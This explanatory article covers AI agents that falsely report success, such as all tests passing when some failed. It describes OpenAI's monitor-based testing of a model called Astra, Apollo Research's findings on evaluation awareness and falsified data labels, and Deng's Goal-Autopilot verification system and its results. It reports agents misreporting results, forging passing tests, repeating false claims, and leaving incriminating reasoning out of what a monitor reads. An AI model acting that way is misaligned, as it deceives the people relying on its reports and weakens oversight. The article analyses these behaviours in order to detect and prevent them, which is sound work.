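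OpenAI tested behaviour under conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had the new model write that turn, and used a language model to simulate the tools. A monitor then flagged misbehaviour and rated its severity. Overstating success usually counts as low severity. Astra received low-severity flags in 13.62% of tasks, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures are not rates of false reports because the flags also cover many other kinds of behaviour.

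The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehavior, which would explain part of the fall. OpenAI judged these cases by the model's written reasoning, and it found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If that is also true here, Astra would be flagged less often even if it misbehaved equally often.

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tasks, the monitor and which figures to publish. The commentary *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that several of OpenAI's claims go beyond its evidence, and that some of the apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. Outside testing helps, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be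 under evaluation. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence either way.

### Hallucination, deception or gaming the score

Anthropic and OpenAI describe very similar behaviour in different terms. Anthropic counts it as hallucination when a model in its test acts as if it had a missing tool, while OpenAI lists its test with the missing search tool under deception. Commentators in 2025 used terms even more loosely. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, thezvi complains that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, "says things", many of them untrue.

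The terms "hallucination", "dishonesty" and "gaming the score" imply different explanations for a false report. Suppose an agent reports that all tests passed when two of them failed. If it misread the log, most people would call the report a hallucination. Researchers at Anthropic who study lie detection use "dishonesty" to mean generating statements the model believes to be false, so the report would be dishonest if the model had registered the failures. The agent would be gaming the score if it had learned that reports of success earn a higher reward. These explanations can overlap, because a model can learn from its rewards to say things it has evidence against. They also call for different fixes, since a clearer log might help an agent that misreads but won't help one whose training rewards false reports.

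The sentence is the same in every case. The "dishonest" summaries in the table contradict the record of the session, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether the model had noticed the failing tests.

The model's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether it knew its report was false. If the reasoning mentions that two tests failed and the model then reports that all of them passed, it did not simply miss the failures. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for reasoning about how the model will be graded, and for signs that the model acted on that reasoning. OpenAI warns that the monitor's judgment relies on interpreting the text and doesn't prove what caused the action.

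Reasoning that shows no sign of deception is much weaker evidence that a false report was an honest mistake. Astra can do more work without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to think about something other than the question. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

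Repeated runs can show whether the errors are mostly of one kind. An agent that misreads logs at random should sometimes report a failure that never happened. If all its errors favour success, an incentive to report success becomes a more likely explanation, although the model might also just expect tests to pass. Researchers could also show the model the same log in a new conversation and ask which tests failed. A correct answer would show that the model can read the log, so the false report would need another explanation.

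Changing the incentives is a stronger test of whether a model is deceiving or misreading. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo then ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained some, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. When asked follow-up questions, Astra also sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. These results look more like deception than misreading, but the explanation of harm could also have made the model more careful in general.

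To test whether carelessness or incentives cause the false confirmations, the delivery company could repeat its timeout case with three prompts. The first would be the usual prompt. The second would add a reminder that a timeout can mean the request failed, and the third would instead add that an honest "I could not confirm the change" counts as a completed case. If the reminder stops the false confirmations, the agent was probably overlooking the timeout. If only the new scoring rule stops them, the agent was probably responding to how it expected to be scored.

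### Checking the claim against the environment

A company can catch many false reports without knowing why the agent made them. It can rerun the tests, look up the order in its database, or check whether the program that supposedly watches the pull requests is running. Unlike a judge that reads the trajectory, these checks can also catch a false claim based on a false tool output.

Some users build checks into the agent's software. yurukusa describes a small program that stops the agent from reporting that work is complete until it has made a tool call to verify it. This offers only modest protection, because the call may test the wrong thing, and the agents in Turing's Terminal-Bench trials had usually run some check even when they failed. The program should also require the check to pass, and it should prevent the agent from rewriting the check, because some agents in long benchmark runs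 have forged passing tests.

Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, turns this into a rule for the whole run:

1. A language model turns the goal into a series of stages, each with a check that a computer can run.
2. An audit compares this plan with the goal. A simple script looks for missing file names, tests and requirements, and a language model then looks for gaps in meaning.
3. At each step, a new session of the agent reads the saved state of the run, does one piece of work and runs the check for that stage.
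4. The run moves to the next stage only if the check has actually run and passed. After too many failed attempts, it stops and records that it failed.

The agent can't declare itself done. The run reaches "done" only when every check along the way has passed. Deng proves that "done" then implies that the goal has been met, under three assumptions. A check never passes when its condition is false, no route to "done" avoids the checks, and the conditions together guarantee the goal. If *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the conditions and *G* is the goal, the last assumption is

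(*g*₁ and *g*₂ and … and *g*ₙ) ⇒ *G*.

The proof is short because passed checks mean the conditions are true, and true conditions mean the goal holds. Meeting the assumptions is harder. In the delivery example, a check that only looked for a "success" message would pass in (b), which breaks the first assumption. A check of the company's records would avoid this, but it would still pass in (c), where only the message is wrong. To meet the last assumption, the plan would also need to check the message.

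### How often Goal-Autopilot claimed false success

Deng tested the system on 20 small programming tasks with hidden traps and 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. He compared it with Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its failures and tries again, and StateFlow, which also divides work into stages but doesn't require the work to pass a check. Each system attempted every task five times with each of three models, with a ten-minute limit per attempt. Deng judged whether the work was correct using separate tests that the agents couldn't see.

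| Outcome | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success, and the work is right | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Claims success, but the work is wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Does not claim success, though the work is right | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stops without success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False success, share of all 1,050 runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| False success, share of claimed successes | 11% | 48% | 47% |

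Deng lists 85 correct successes for Goal-Autopilot, but his success rates for the two sets of tasks imply 80. The column also adds up to 1,050 if the figure is 80.

Goal-Autopilot's false-success rate of 0.95% is low partly because the system rarely claimed success. When it did, the claim was wrong 11% of the time, which is the figure that someone who receives a "done" message needs. It solved no problems on SWE-bench Lite, where it stopped without claiming success in 745 of 750 runs and falsely claimed success in the other five. On the small tasks, its false-success rate was 1.67%, compared with 3.33% for StateFlow, a difference that chance could explain.

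In 866 of the 1,050 runs, the audit rejected the plan before the agent had done any work. These runs provide little evidence about whether the checks work, because an agent that never starts can't falsely claim success. Of the 184 runs that passed the audit, 5.4% ended in a false claim. Deng attributes the gap between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow to the required checks, but StateFlow also had no audit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the checks from that of the audit. Running a version with the checks but no audit on the same tasks would help separate them.

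The audit addresses a weakness in the plans. In an earlier trial without it, the weakest model produced three false successes in seven tasks. One goal required a file called "hello.py", but the model's plan checked for "hellopy.py". Another required the program to reject several kinds of unsafe input, but the plan reduced this to a single check. In such cases the agent can pass every check honestly and still fail the task. But the audit also blocks good plans. In a pilot of 35 runs, it stopped seven that would have produced correct work.

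Deng argues that an unsupervised agent should err towards stopping, because a person can pick up an unfinished task, while a wrong patch may spread into other software before anyone looks at it. This is reasonable for work that someone will review the next morning, but less convincing when a customer needs a delivery moved today. A system that stops 88% of the time also leaves most of the work to people.

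The experiment also shows how a fault in the test software can look like hallucination. In the first round, the software rejected a setting, so the other two systems produced no output, and the scoring program counted every one of their runs as fabricated success. Deng corrected the error and repeated all 2,100 runs of these two systems. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, so other teams still need to test the method, preferably on tasks that agents can sometimes solve.

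Even a reliable version would cover only claims that a program can test. It could confirm that an order has moved or that a patch passes its tests, but not that a summary includes everything important or that a recommendation is sound. Someone also has to think of each check in advance. For example, a program could easily have compared the shop's payment details with its real account, but only if someone had expected the agent to invent an account.
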